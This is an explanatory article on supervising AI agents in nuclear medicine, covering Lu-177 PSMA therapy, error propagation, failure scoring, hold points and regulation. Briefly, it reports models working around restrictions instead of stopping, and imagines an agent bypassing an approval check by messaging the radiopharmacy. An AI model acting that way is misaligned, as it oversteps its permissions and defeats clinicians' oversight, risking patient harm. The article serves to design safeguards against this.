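# Testing and supervising AI agents in nuclear medicine

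## What AI agents do in nuclear medicine and how their errors reach patients

Nuclear medicine uses radiopharmaceuticals, drugs that carry a radioactive atom, to image and treat disease. The drug gathers in certain tissues, where its radiation either lets a scanner map the drug's location or, with a different atom, kills the surrounding cells. The scans show function, such as how much sugar a tumour takes up or how much of a given protein it carries. The usual scan for cancer is PET/CT, which lays a map of drug uptake (PET) over an anatomical image (CT).

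Artificial intelligence has spread quickly through nuclear medicine research. Kaiser, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine*, found uses for it at every step, from the detector inside the scanner to the forecast of a patient's outcome, but little of it in routine care. Most of these programs do one job each. Recently, a few research groups have built AI agents, in which a language model plans steps, calls other programs to carry them out and acts on the results. The harm an agent's mistake can do depends largely on where the agent is used between a patient's referral and the injection.

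### One patient's path

An invented patient, aged 72 and weighing 84 kg, has prostate cancer that has spread and keeps growing despite drugs that block male hormones. His oncologist or urologist asks the nuclear medicine department about Lu-177 PSMA therapy, sold as Pluvicto. The drug joins lutetium-177, a radioactive metal, to a molecule that binds PSMA, a protein that most prostate cancers carry in large amounts. Kratochwil, Fendler and colleagues (2023), in the *Joint EANM/SNMMI procedure guideline* for this therapy, prefer the request to come from a tumour board, a meeting of all the specialties that treat the disease.

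The drug only works on tumours that carry the protein, so the man first has a PSMA PET/CT, a scan with a weakly radioactive tracer that binds the same protein. In *PSMA PET/CT*, Fendler, Eiber and colleagues (2023) require documented PSMA in the metastases before treatment. A nuclear medicine physician still reads the images and writes the report manually, often with no more help than speech recognition, according to *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*. Kratochwil and colleagues advise against treating a patient whose lesions of 1 cm or more take up less than half as much tracer as the parotid, a salivary gland. They also want a CT, MRI or bone scan alongside the PET, to look for tumour that has lost the protein and would escape the drug.

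The nuclear medicine specialist then weighs the treatment with the referring physicians and discusses it with the patient. Blood tests no more than five days old show whether his bone marrow, kidneys and liver can tolerate it. In the United States, an authorized user, a physician licensed to prescribe radioactive material, signs a written directive that states the drug and the amount. The amount is usually the same for every patient. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), the current Pluvicto label, sets it at 7.4 GBq every six weeks for six doses and permits one reduction, to 5.9 GBq, after side effects. In the three trials it reports, 3.5% to 6% of patients had their dose reduced because of side effects.

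The manufacturer ships a vial, which only authorized staff may receive. They measure its radioactivity in a dose calibrator, a radiation detector shaped like a well, before the injection and measure what remains afterwards. The difference is the amount the patient received. This check compares a physical amount with the order and doesn't depend on anybody's records. It can't show whether the order was right or whether the patient should have the drug at all.

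A trained staff member injects the drug into a vein with a syringe over one to ten minutes, or gives it by drip over about half an hour. More than two hours later, the department should take at least one scan, using the gamma rays that lutetium also emits. The physician uses it to check that the drug went where it should and did not leak out at the needle. Most EU countries treat this scan as mandatory, but it is relatively uncommon in parts of the United States. The specialist remains responsible for aftercare, which includes new blood counts two to three weeks after each dose.

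### Activity, decay, absorbed dose and SUV

Activity is the amount of radioactivity that the physician orders and the dose calibrator measures. One becquerel (Bq) is one atom decaying per second, so 7.4 GBq is 7.4 billion decays per second. American departments often use an older unit, the curie, and would write the same activity as 200 mCi.

The activity in a vial of lutetium-177 falls during storage. The half-life is 6.65 days, so the activity left after *t* days is the starting activity × 2^(−*t*/6.65). A vial with 7.4 GBq at noon on Tuesday has 7.4 × 2^(−1/6.65) = 6.67 GBq at noon on Wednesday. The label specifies 7.4 GBq ± 10% at the time of administration, so the minimum is 6.66 GBq and a one-day delay uses up almost the whole margin.

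Absorbed dose is the energy that the radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, measured in gray (Gy), where 1 Gy is one joule per kilogram. It depends on where the drug goes in a patient's body and how long it stays there. From measurements in 29 trial patients, FDA reports a mean kidney dose of 0.42 Gy for each GBq injected. One 7.4 GBq injection therefore delivers an average of 3.1 Gy to the kidneys, and six deliver about 19 Gy. The dose varies widely between patients. The standard deviation is 0.19 Gy per GBq, so the same injection delivers 4.5 Gy to the kidneys of a patient one standard deviation above the mean and 1.7 Gy to those of a patient one standard deviation below.

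Specialists disagree on what to do about that variation. Kratochwil and colleagues point to the good safety record of the fixed activity. They regard dosimetry, the calculation of each patient's absorbed dose, as optional for standard treatment and see no medical need to consult a physicist routinely. *Use of 177Lu prostate-specific membrane antigen therapy in metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer*, a joint statement of Austrian medical societies, cites the same variation as grounds for individual dosimetry and requires that a medical physicist be available. Researchers have not yet established whether adjusting treatment to the measured dose extends patients' lives or improves their quality of life.

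The standardized uptake value, or SUV, belongs to the PET scan. It compares the tracer concentration in a piece of tissue with the concentration that would result if the tracer spread evenly through the body:

SUV = tissue concentration (kBq/mL) ÷ [injected activity (kBq) ÷ body weight (g)]

Both activities must refer to the same moment, because the tracer decays. Suppose the man receives 168 MBq of tracer. Spread evenly over his 84,000 g, that is 2 kBq per gram, so a bone metastasis with 24 kBq/mL has an SUV of 12. If someone at the scanner types 48 kg instead of 84, the calculated average rises to 3.5 kBq per gram and the SUV of the same metastasis falls to 6.9.

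Kratochwil and colleagues would actively encourage the therapy only in patients whose lesions mostly take up more tracer than the parotid, which they put at an SUV of roughly 10. The typing error moves the man from above that threshold to below it. Software with a fixed SUV cut-off would therefore misjudge the metastasis, but a physician who compares it with the parotid by eye would still judge it correctly, because the wrong weight lowers both values by the same factor.

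### What makes software an agent

*Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent of this kind as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to outside tools and some freedom over which to use, when and how. The model receives a task, writes down a next step, calls a tool and uses the result to choose the following step. The loop ends when the model reaches the goal, hits a critical error or runs out of its allotted budget. Some tools look things up (a guideline, an old report), some compute (an organ outline, a dose), and some act outside the software, for example by booking an appointment.

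A single-task model has no such loop. A program that outlines tumours, for example, takes in a PET scan and returns an outline. The larger model in *Vision-Language Models for Automated 3D PET/CT Report Generation* (2025) turns an entire PET/CT scan into a written report, but it also maps one input to one output and picks no steps along the way. *End-to-End PET/CT Interpretation and Quantification with an LLM-Orchestrated AI Agent* (Choi, Bae and Na, 2026) describes an agent built in Seoul for the same assignment. It has to find the right images among the raw files, align PET with CT, convert the counts to SUV, call an outlining model and handle whatever that model returns.

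Agents are meant to work around problems, but this also creates a risk particular to them. When the outlining tool fails, the Seoul agent falls back on a second language model that looks at the images. This lets it keep working on messy hospital data, but two drafts that look alike may rest on quite different methods, and a reader would have to open the log to find out. Bluethgen and colleagues therefore advise starting with a single model call, using a fixed workflow where the steps are known (which they think covers many radiology tasks), and using an agent only where its flexibility justifies the added cost and risk.

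### Drafting, recommending and acting

An agent drafts when it produces text or a measurement that an expert must still read and sign. It recommends when its output favours a choice about the patient, such as treating or not treating. It acts when it changes something outside the software without anyone approving the change first, for example by sending a report to the oncologist or an order to the radiopharmacy.

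How a hospital sets up an agent can change which group it belongs to. If a department files every draft automatically after an hour unless a physician objects, it is running an acting agent, even if the manual classifies it differently. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a review from a neighbouring specialty, describes the general aim as software that does the work and returns it to a person only for judgment or authorization. In radiopharmaceutical therapy, much of the process requires one or the other.

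Researchers have so far built tools mostly for the middle of this process. For scheduling and tracer logistics, *Towards Integrated Clinical-Computational Nuclear Medicine* (Farhadi, Esfahani and colleagues, 2025) describes only conventional automation. The Seoul agent drafts scan reports, but for lung cancer and a sugar-based tracer (FDG), so it would not yet help the man in the example. For PSMA scans there is single-task software, such as the lesion outlining in *Towards Routine AI-Based PET/CT and SPECT/CT Lesion Segmentation and Tracking* (2026). For the treatment decision, *TheraAgent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts from reports, blood values and clinical notes whether a patient will respond to Lu-177 PSMA therapy. A clinician who reads "no response expected" beside a patient's name will probably treat that prediction as a recommendation, although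 formally it is not one.

Tzanis, Klontzas and Tzortzakakis (2026), in *DosimeTron*, describe an agent of the same name that calculates absorbed dose. It simulates the physics of radiation inside the patient's own anatomy and reports the dose to each organ. The name could mislead a hospital that is planning therapy, because DosimeTron worked on PSMA PET scans and calculates the dose from the diagnostic tracer, not from lutetium. Predicting the lutetium dose from such a scan remains a proposal. Abdollahi, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Dosimetry in PSMA-Targeted Radiopharmaceutical Therapies*, tested the idea on 640 simulated patients. With the best tracer, their predictions missed the tumour dose by as little as 8% on average and the dose to normal organs by 10% to 20%. Real patients may not follow the equations that generated the simulated ones.

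None of these agents writes an activity order, measures a vial or releases an injection.

### How a wrong number reaches the patient

Errors in nuclear medicine software can be harder to spot than a missed fracture on an X-ray, partly because many of the outputs are physical quantities. A missed fracture is still visible to the next person who reads the image, but an incorrect SUV of 6.9 looks as plausible as an SUV of 12, and finding the error requires checking the patient's weight, the injected activity and the clock times. Even a correctly calculated value may not carry over from one machine to another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine (2015-2025)*, Alpizar-Rojas, Jaromirski-Segura and colleagues (2026) stress how much the values depend on the scanner, the scan protocol and the image reconstruction method.

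Errors can also come from misjudging normal uptake. Healthy organs take up tracer, and which ones light up depends on the tracer. The VISION trial, which led to Pluvicto's approval, compared tumours with the liver on scans with the tracer gallium-68 PSMA-11. Another common tracer, fluorine-18 PSMA-1007, leaves the body mainly through the liver, which therefore looks much brighter. Software that applied the VISION rule to a PSMA-1007 scan could lead to a man being refused treatment even though his tumours take up the drug well. Agents have misread normal uptake in practice. Choi and colleagues found that theirs often mistook normal activity in the bowel or pelvis for metastases.

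An early error can affect more than one later decision. The man whose weight was entered as 48 kg must also have his kidneys checked between doses. FDA specifies the Cockcroft–Gault formula with actual body weight, which for a man is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × blood creatinine). With his correct weight and a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, the result is 50 mL a minute. At 48 kg it is 28, and below 30 the instruction is to withhold the drug. The label calls for a confirmed value, but a second blood test combined with the same wrong weight will appear to confirm the low result. A single typing error therefore makes his tumours look like poor targets and his kidneys look unfit for treatment, and the two findings seem to support each other. A nurse who has just helped him onto the table would notice that 48 kg is wrong, but an agent has only the record.

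A rule about which record to prefer does not solve this either. To test DosimeTron, Tzanis and colleagues gave it a false tracer and a false activity in the chat. It kept the values stored in the scan file and reported the conflict, which is the right response to a mistaken user. But if the scan file is wrong, the same rule preserves the error. Chaining agents would add another route for errors. TheraAgent works from written scan reports, so a metastasis invented by a drafting agent would reach it as an established finding.

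The final step, injecting the drug, cannot be undone. A radiotherapy team can shape an external beam and watch its delivery as it happens, but, as Farhadi and colleagues note, an injected drug spreads according to the patient's biology. Lutetium lodged in tissue keeps irradiating it for weeks. For an overdose, FDA can offer only supportive care and ways to speed up excretion, such as forced diuresis and frequent emptying of the bladder.

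For now, the fixed activity reduces this danger. The 7.4 GBq figure does not depend on the scan, so an agent that misreads the scan can put the wrong man forward for treatment, or keep the right one from it, without changing the size of the dose. Wrongly withholding treatment can also do harm, since median survival in VISION was 15.3 months with the drug and 11.3 without. If hospitals begin to set the activity by individual dosimetry, the calculation will depend on the scan, and an early mistake could result in a patient receiving too much activity. Alpizar-Rojas and colleagues raise that worry about AI-based dose estimates in general.

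### How much direct evidence there is

Very little of this is based on experience with agents. The survey *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites agents for chest CT, heart MRI, brain imaging and lung nodules, but only a handful for nuclear medicine, including TheraAgent and Agent-MIRA, which retrieves PET images. The Seoul team tested its agent on 170 past patients from one hospital, Tzanis and colleagues used 597 archived scans from a public collection, and Chen and colleagues used 35 real patients and 400 synthetic ones. All three studies were retrospective, and no physician treated a patient differently because of the agent's output. Choi and colleagues state that they did not assess their agent's effect on reading time, decisions or outcomes.

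There is more evidence on other AI in nuclear medicine, but it has similar faults. Alpizar-Rojas and colleagues found mostly retrospective, single-centre studies with little testing on outside data. The firmest knowledge is about who should have the drug, how much to give, and what to measure before and after, and it comes from drug trials and departments that worked without AI. The two weight examples are calculated from published formulas and thresholds. They show that such an error could pass through an agent, but no study has measured how often this would happen.

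## Deciding what an agent may do and who must approve it

None of the agents built so far orders or releases a radioactive drug, but only because their developers didn't connect the tools to do so. A later version could include more tools, or a hospital's IT staff could add them. Before a department uses an agent, it has to decide what the software may do alone, what it may do once a person approves, and what it may never do. The law settles part of this, mainly who must sign a therapy order, and the hospital decides most of the rest.

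### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should start from the agent's tools, because its intended purpose is a poor guide to what it can do. *Agentic systems in radiology* (Tzanis, Adams and colleagues, 2025, not to be confused with Bluethgen's review) describes the language model as the agent's brain and the tools as its body. The model can propose any action, but it needs a tool to carry it out. An agent whose tools only read scan files and calculate SUVs can't cancel an appointment, even if it reasons badly. An agent with a web browser or a command line can do more things than anyone could list, so the department should replace that general tool with a few narrow ones.

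For each action, staff then ask how bad the result of an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely someone is to notice in time. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), suggests a similar scheme that sorts generative AI functions by the consequence of a wrong output and by what the software does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four steps for what the software does: information, information that directs an action, supervised action and fully autonomous action. A hospital should also consider the chance of detection, since a serious error that everybody sees at once may do less harm than a moderate one that nobody sees.

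For the man with prostate cancer in the earlier example, a department might sort the actions as follows. This is an illustration and does not come from a published standard.

| Action | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read scan files, blood results and old reports | Agent alone | Changes nothing in the record |
| Outline tumours and calculate SUVs | Agent alone, with the result marked as unreviewed | Easy to repeat, though a wrong value looks plausible |
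| Draft a sentence of the scan report | Nuclear medicine physician approves | The oncologist will act on it |
| Move an injection appointment | Radiopharmacist approves | The drug keeps decaying |
| Fill in an activity order | Authorized user checks and signs | Nobody can take the drug back out |
| Change a weight or an activity in the patient's record | Forbidden | Later calculations would inherit the change |
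| Sign a written directive or release a vial | Forbidden | The law requires a person to sign, and release leads straight to injection |
| Change its own permissions or delete its log | Forbidden | Would undo every other limit |

Scheduling shows why the list has to be specific. Several counties in Finland use a platform called BeeHealthy that books appointments without any human involvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a report from a 2026 conference of the Royal College of Radiologists. That seems reasonable for a consultation, because a bad booking can be fixed with a phone call. But a fluorine-18 tracer loses half its activity in about 110 minutes, so moving a PET scan to later the same afternoon can spoil it. A lutetium appointment can move by about a day. The list should therefore treat moving a consultation, a PET scan and a lutetium appointment as three separate actions,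 with only the consultation in the automatic group.

At the same conference, Hatim Abdulhussein, who heads a health innovation body in the English NHS, said that "every agent should be paired with a human". That is a sound default for anything that reaches a patient, but the human must be able to spot the agent's errors. If an agent moves an injection from Tuesday to Thursday, a booking clerk has no reason to object, but a radiopharmacist knows when the vial expires and can tell whether Thursday is too late.

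### Scoring three failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) puts numbers on these judgments. It comes from engineering, and radiotherapy departments have long used it on procedures that don't involve AI. A team writes down each way an action can fail and scores it from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability. A higher detectability score means the failure is harder to detect, and 10 means it is almost impossible to detect. The team multiplies the three scores and deals with the failures with the highest products first.

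The scores below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an agent in nuclear medicine. Detectability here means the number of errors out of ten that no check catches in time to prevent the harm.

In the report sentence, the agent calls normal activity in the pelvis a metastasis, a mistake that Choi and colleagues' agent often made with another tracer. This could change the man's treatment, so severity is 6, and occurrence is also 6. Detectability is 2, assuming a physician compares the draft with the images and catches eight in ten such errors.

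The next action to score is rescheduling the appointment. A vial holds 7.4 GBq at noon on Tuesday, and the agent resolves a calendar clash by moving the injection to noon on Thursday. By then the vial holds 7.4 × 2^(−2/6.65) = 6.0 GBq, well below the label's minimum of 6.66 GBq. Severity is 4 because the patient has to wait for a new vial but does not receive an overdose. Occurrence is 3. If the agent can reschedule without approval, detectability is 8, because the dose calibrator would show the low reading on Thursday, too late to save the dose, and staff would catch the error earlier only if they happened to look at the calendar.

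For the activity order, the failure is a missed dose reduction. The man's physician reduced his dose to 5.9 GBq after side effects, but the agent misses the note and enters the usual 7.4 GBq, which is 25% more. Severity is 9, because the injection is irreversible and he has already tolerated the drug badly. Occurrence is only 2, since few patients have a reduced dose. Detectability is 2 if the authorized user checks the order against the notes. The dose calibrator would not reveal the error, because the vial would match the order.

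| Action | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product | Product if reviewers miss 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a report sentence | 6 | 6 | 2 | 72 | 216 |
| Move the appointment | 4 | 3 | 8 | 96 | 96 |
| Prepare the activity order | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 108 |

The ranking is sensitive to how many errors reviewers miss. If they miss two in ten, the appointment ranks first and the activity order last. If they miss three in ten, the report sentence rises to 108 and overtakes the appointment. If they miss six in ten, the activity order also overtakes the appointment, which is then last. The appointment's score stays the same throughout because nobody reviews it. A department that overestimates its reviewers would therefore spend its effort on appointments and neglect activity orders.

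The assumption is especially doubtful for the order. In the trials on the Pluvicto label, at most 6% of patients had their dose reduced, so a form that always shows 7.4 GBq would be right for at least 94 patients in 100. An authorized user who has signed dozens of correct forms may well stop checking the notes. The department could require the physician to type the activity instead of confirming it, or the form could show the previous dose and any reduction beside the box.

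Requiring a radiopharmacist's approval adds about a minute to each move. If the radiopharmacist misses two errors in ten, the detectability score for the appointment falls from 8 to 2 and the product from 96 to 24.

Multiplying the scores is a rough convention, because they are rankings and a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. The activity order's product is 36, but so is that of a trivial annoyance with severity 1, occurrence 6 and detectability 6, and a department should treat the two differently. The simplest remedy is a rule that overrides the product and requires a person's approval for any action that could cause a failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however rare the failure is and however good the reviewers are. The method also has no score for reversibility, so a team has to include it in the severity score or, better, assess it separately.

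### Enforcing the limits in software

Developers usually tell an agent what to do in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before each task. An instruction such as "never move an injection" will often work, but the model still decides whether to follow it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that in most cases where its models took unintended actions on real websites, they worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The most important limits therefore belong in the hospital's other systems, where the agent can't change them.

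*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes agents in kidney medicine that propose or carry out actions within permitted scopes and refer other cases to clinicians. In nuclear medicine, the first step is read-only access. The agent can open files in the image archive and patient record but cannot change them, and its drafts go into a separate holding area. If the agent finds a weight of 48 kg in the scan file and 84 kg in last month's notes, it can report the conflict, but someone with access to the patient has to make any correction.

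The agent also needs its own credentials. If it ran under a physician's login, the order system could not tell the physician's signature from the agent's, and the log would attribute both to the physician. A separate account also lets the hospital restrict the agent's access to one patient and one task, and switch it off without locking anyone out. Abdulhussein's team rates agents on twelve kinds of risk, including reach, lifespan and access to data, and an account's settings can limit all three.

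A hold point is a step at which the software cannot continue until a named person approves. For the activity order, the agent could place a draft in the holding area. The order system would then show the draft to the authorized user with the previous dose, the latest blood results and their dates, taken directly from the record and not from the agent's summary. The authorized user would approve the order from a personal account. The system would store that approval with the exact content of the order, so that any later change to the drug, patient or activity cancels the approval. The radiopharmacy would receive the order only after the approval is stored. If nobody responds, the order would stay in the holding area.

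The order system has to check whether an approval has arrived, because a faulty agent could get this wrong if it did the check itself. The department should also look for ways around this check. For example, an agent that has no access to the order system but can send messages could write to the radiopharmacy that the physician has approved 7.4 GBq for Tuesday, and a busy technologist might prepare the vial. The radiopharmacy should therefore accept orders only from the order system, and every message from the agent should be labeled with its source.

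Fixed formats can remove some errors before they reach a reviewer. Tzanis, Adams and colleagues describe guided generation, in which the software restricts a model's output to set fields and permitted values. A Pluvicto form could accept only 7.4 or 5.9 GBq, so a misplaced decimal point could not produce an order for 74 GBq. The form would not catch the wrong dose for the man in the example, because that dose is one of the two permitted values. A physician who wants another activity would have to write the order by hand.

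A department needs a log to find out what went wrong, though a log doesn't prevent errors. The log should record which files the agent opened, which tools it called, what they returned, which version of the model ran, and who approved or changed the result. For an agent like the one in Seoul, it should also flag each time a fallback method replaced the usual one. The agent's account should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them.

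A hospital can test these limits more thoroughly than it can test the agent. Before the agent goes live, staff can log in with its account and try every forbidden action on the list. Panagiotis Kouvaros, a researcher at the company Safe Intelligence, told the same London conference that mathematical proofs of robustness work for models that read a single image but not for agents, which fetch outside data and behave differently from run to run. All the evidence on nuclear medicine agents is still retrospective, so it can't show how well these limits work in a busy department.

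### The signature and the checks in US law

Section 35.40 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules requires a person, the authorized user, to sign and date a written directive before a patient receives any therapeutic dosage of a radioactive drug. For a drug like Pluvicto, the directive must include the patient's name, the drug, the dosage and the route, according to eCFR's *Written directives*, the government's online text as of June 2026. If waiting would endanger the patient, an oral directive is enough, but a written one must follow within 48 hours. The authorized user must also sign any change to the dosage before the injection, with a similar exception for urgent cases. An agent that notices the missing reduction to 5.9 GBq could therefore prepare the revision, but it would not take effect until the authorized user signed it.

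Software can't be an authorized user, because the rules define one as a physician, dentist or podiatrist who has the required training or is named on a licence. Section 35.40 does not restrict who fills in the written directive before the authorized user signs it. Its wording therefore allows an agent to draft the whole directive and the authorized user to sign it after a brief glance.

Section 35.41 covers what happens between the signature and the injection. The hospital must have written procedures that give "high confidence" that staff verify the patient's identity and that each administration follows the directive. eCFR's *Procedures for administrations requiring a written directive* also includes "checking both manual and computer-generated dose calculations". This is the closest the rules come to addressing agents, but they don't say that the checker must be a person, or independent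 of whoever did the calculation. A hospital that let an agent check its own arithmetic would have trouble arguing that this gives high confidence. It would have a stronger case if it used a second, separate program as an extra check.

The rules on supervision are written for people. NRC staff explain in their answers to frequently asked questions that someone who is not an authorized user may give the drug under an authorized user's supervision, and that the supervisor usually doesn't have to be on site. The hospital must instruct this "supervised individual" in its procedures, and the individual must follow the authorized user's instructions. These rules are hard to read as covering software, and the more natural reading is that an agent is equipment and that the hospital and the authorized user are responsible for what it does.

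NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing* (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of these rules on 27 July, and comments closed on 10 September. The existing rules still apply, and a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final version. The proposal would still require the authorized user's signature for therapy but would drop the written directive for diagnostic use of iodine-131. It would define a physician as "an individual licensed" by a state or territory to prescribe drugs, which would not make it any easier for software to qualify.

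One proposed change would affect the hold points. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), hospitals would approve authorized users for diagnostic work themselves, while those for therapy would stay on the licence. The order system's list of approvers would then have to combine the hospital's own approvals with the names on the licence, and for therapy it must match the licence exactly. Many hospitals are regulated by their state instead of the NRC, under an agreement between the two, and need to check the state's version of the rules.

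Before using an agent with its first patient, a department should rewrite its section 35.41 procedures. The NRC gave similar advice about new drugs in a 2024 notice on reported errors, which imposed no new requirements. According to ASTRO's *NRC releases Information Notice on administration of radiopharmaceuticals* (2024), hospitals planning new treatments should first update their procedures so that they can give the new drug as the directive specifies. An agent that fills in orders changes the same steps as a new drug does.

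### When FDA treats the agent as a device

The NRC regulates how the hospital uses radioactive material. Separately, the software may need FDA's permission, depending on what it does. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's final guidance on that exemption. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes.

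AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* summarizes the four conditions that software must meet to qualify. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with patient data or general medical information, such as guidelines. It may support a professional's decision but not replace the professional's judgment. And the professional must be able to review the reasoning behind a recommendation, so as not to depend on the software alone. The last two conditions assume that a clinician reads the output before anything happens. An agent that acts on its own conclusions about treatment, without that review, would have difficulty meeting them.

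The first condition rules out most of the agents in this field, including the Seoul agent and DosimeTron, which both work from scans. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the January revision changes little for such tools. But FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against software that takes a radiologist's own findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalizes it. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes this example.

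"Draft a report sentence" also covers two different tasks. If the physician dictates "intense uptake in the third lumbar vertebra" and the agent writes the conclusion, FDA probably won't regulate the agent. But an agent that finds the uptake in the images is a device, even if the finished sentence is identical.

TheraAgent is harder to classify. It doesn't read the images itself, so it may pass the first condition. But it gives a single prediction, and FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations covers cases in which only one option is clinically appropriate. Men with advanced prostate cancer often have more than one reasonable option. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the guidance doesn't explain how FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

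FDA has no settled policy on AI agents as such. Its August discussion paper includes 26 questions, some of them on agentic systems, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and changes no requirements. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported hundreds of them. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Many companies prefer products that fall outside FDA's oversight. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

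Under one idea in the paper, FDA would evaluate the final product as configured for real use, not just the underlying language model, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Tools and permissions are part of that configuration, so a hospital that gave an approved drafting agent access to the appointment system would be running a product FDA had never evaluated.

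### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that reads scans for diagnosis will normally count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

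Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each output. The Act requires confirmation by two people only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, and it has no equivalent rule for medicine. For other uses, the degree of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. A hospital could therefore satisfy Article 14 for low-risk actions with a stop button and a well-trained supervisor, but it would still have to decide where to put hold points, at which the agent must wait for approval.

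These duties also do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028. A hospital signing a contract for an agent should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date, and could write the oversight duties into the contract now.

Existing radiation rules already apply. Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which member states had to put into national law by February 2018, places every medical exposure under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, meaning a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national law entitles to take that responsibility. Article 56 requires exposures of target volumes in radiotherapy to be individually planned and their delivery verified, and the directive's definition of radiotherapy includes treatment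 with radioactive drugs. Under a strict reading, this requirement is hard to reconcile with giving every man the same 7.4 GBq.

The directive is less strict about standardised treatments in its rules on medical physics experts, the specialists who advise on radiation dose. Article 58 requires such an expert to be "closely involved" in radiotherapy, but only "involved" in standardised treatments with radioactive drugs. It doesn't define "standardised", so supporters of the fixed activity can argue that Lu-177 PSMA therapy qualifies. Supporters of individual dosimetry can answer that Article 56 has no exception for standardised treatments.

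An agent that calculates absorbed dose would make individual planning cheaper, which would weaken one practical argument for the fixed activity. It would not replace the expert, because the directive defines the expert as an individual or, where national law allows, a group of individuals. But the directive doesn't specify whether the expert must repeat the agent's calculation, check a sample or only approve the method. Until national regulators settle this, the department has to decide. The severity rule suggests that an expert should approve, for each patient, any calculation that could change the activity.

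## Testing a scan-reading agent on past patients

Every score in the failure analysis above was a guess, but a department can replace some of them with measured error rates by running the agent on scans of past patients. Physicians have already reported those scans, and a mistake by the agent can't harm anyone. The fullest published example is the test of the Seoul agent, although it covers lung cancer and the tracer FDG, not prostate cancer and PSMA.

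### How the Seoul agent reads a scan

Choi and colleagues built the agent in three layers. In the top layer, a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plans the analysis and chooses the next tool. The middle layer holds a description of each tool, with its inputs and expected output, and translates a request such as "outline the lesions" into a command. In the bottom layer, ordinary Python programs carry out the command.

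After the agent has chosen and aligned the images and calculated the SUVs, one program outlines likely tumours on the PET. It comes from AutoPET, a public competition in lesion outlining. Another program, TotalSegmentator, outlines the organs on the CT. The agent then calculates the highest SUV and the volume of active tumour from the tumour outlines.

Next it produces pictures for a version of Gemini that can view images. These include PET slices laid over CT and a maximum-intensity projection, a flat view of the whole body that keeps only the brightest point along each line of sight. Gemini describes each lesion and sorts it as primary tumour, lymph node, metastasis or normal uptake, and the agent writes these answers into the draft. Conventional programs supply the outlines and SUVs, but a general-purpose model strongly influences what is counted as cancer. Choi and colleagues also tried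 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B and saw broadly similar results, which suggests that the errors are not specific to Gemini.

After each tool call, the agent checks for a missing output, a number outside the valid range or a crash. These checks catch a tool that breaks, but an outline around normal bowel with a believable SUV would pass all of them.

The agent also falls back to a visual reading when the tumour outline comes back empty. An empty outline nearly always means the tool failed if everyone in the group has a tumour, but it is often correct in patients scanned after successful treatment. In those patients, the fallback could turn a correct negative into a false alarm. The Seoul test could not reveal this problem because it included only patients scanned before treatment.

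### What the staging results mean for a reviewer

Choi and colleagues tested the agent on 170 adults who had their first FDG PET/CT for lung cancer at the hospital in 2018. For each patient, they compared three of the agent's answers with the physician's original report: whether there was a primary tumour, whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and whether it had spread further. The predictive values in the table are calculated from their counts.

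| | Primary tumour | Lymph nodes | Distant metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 170 | 99 | 47 |
| Found by the agent | 170 | 84 | 33 |
| Missed | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Patients without the finding | 0 | 71 | 123 |
| Correctly cleared | – | 28 | 80 |
| False alarms | – | 43 | 43 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Specificity | – | 39.4% | 65.0% |
| Positive predictive value | – | 66.1% | 43.4% |
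| Negative predictive value | – | 65.1% | 85.1% |

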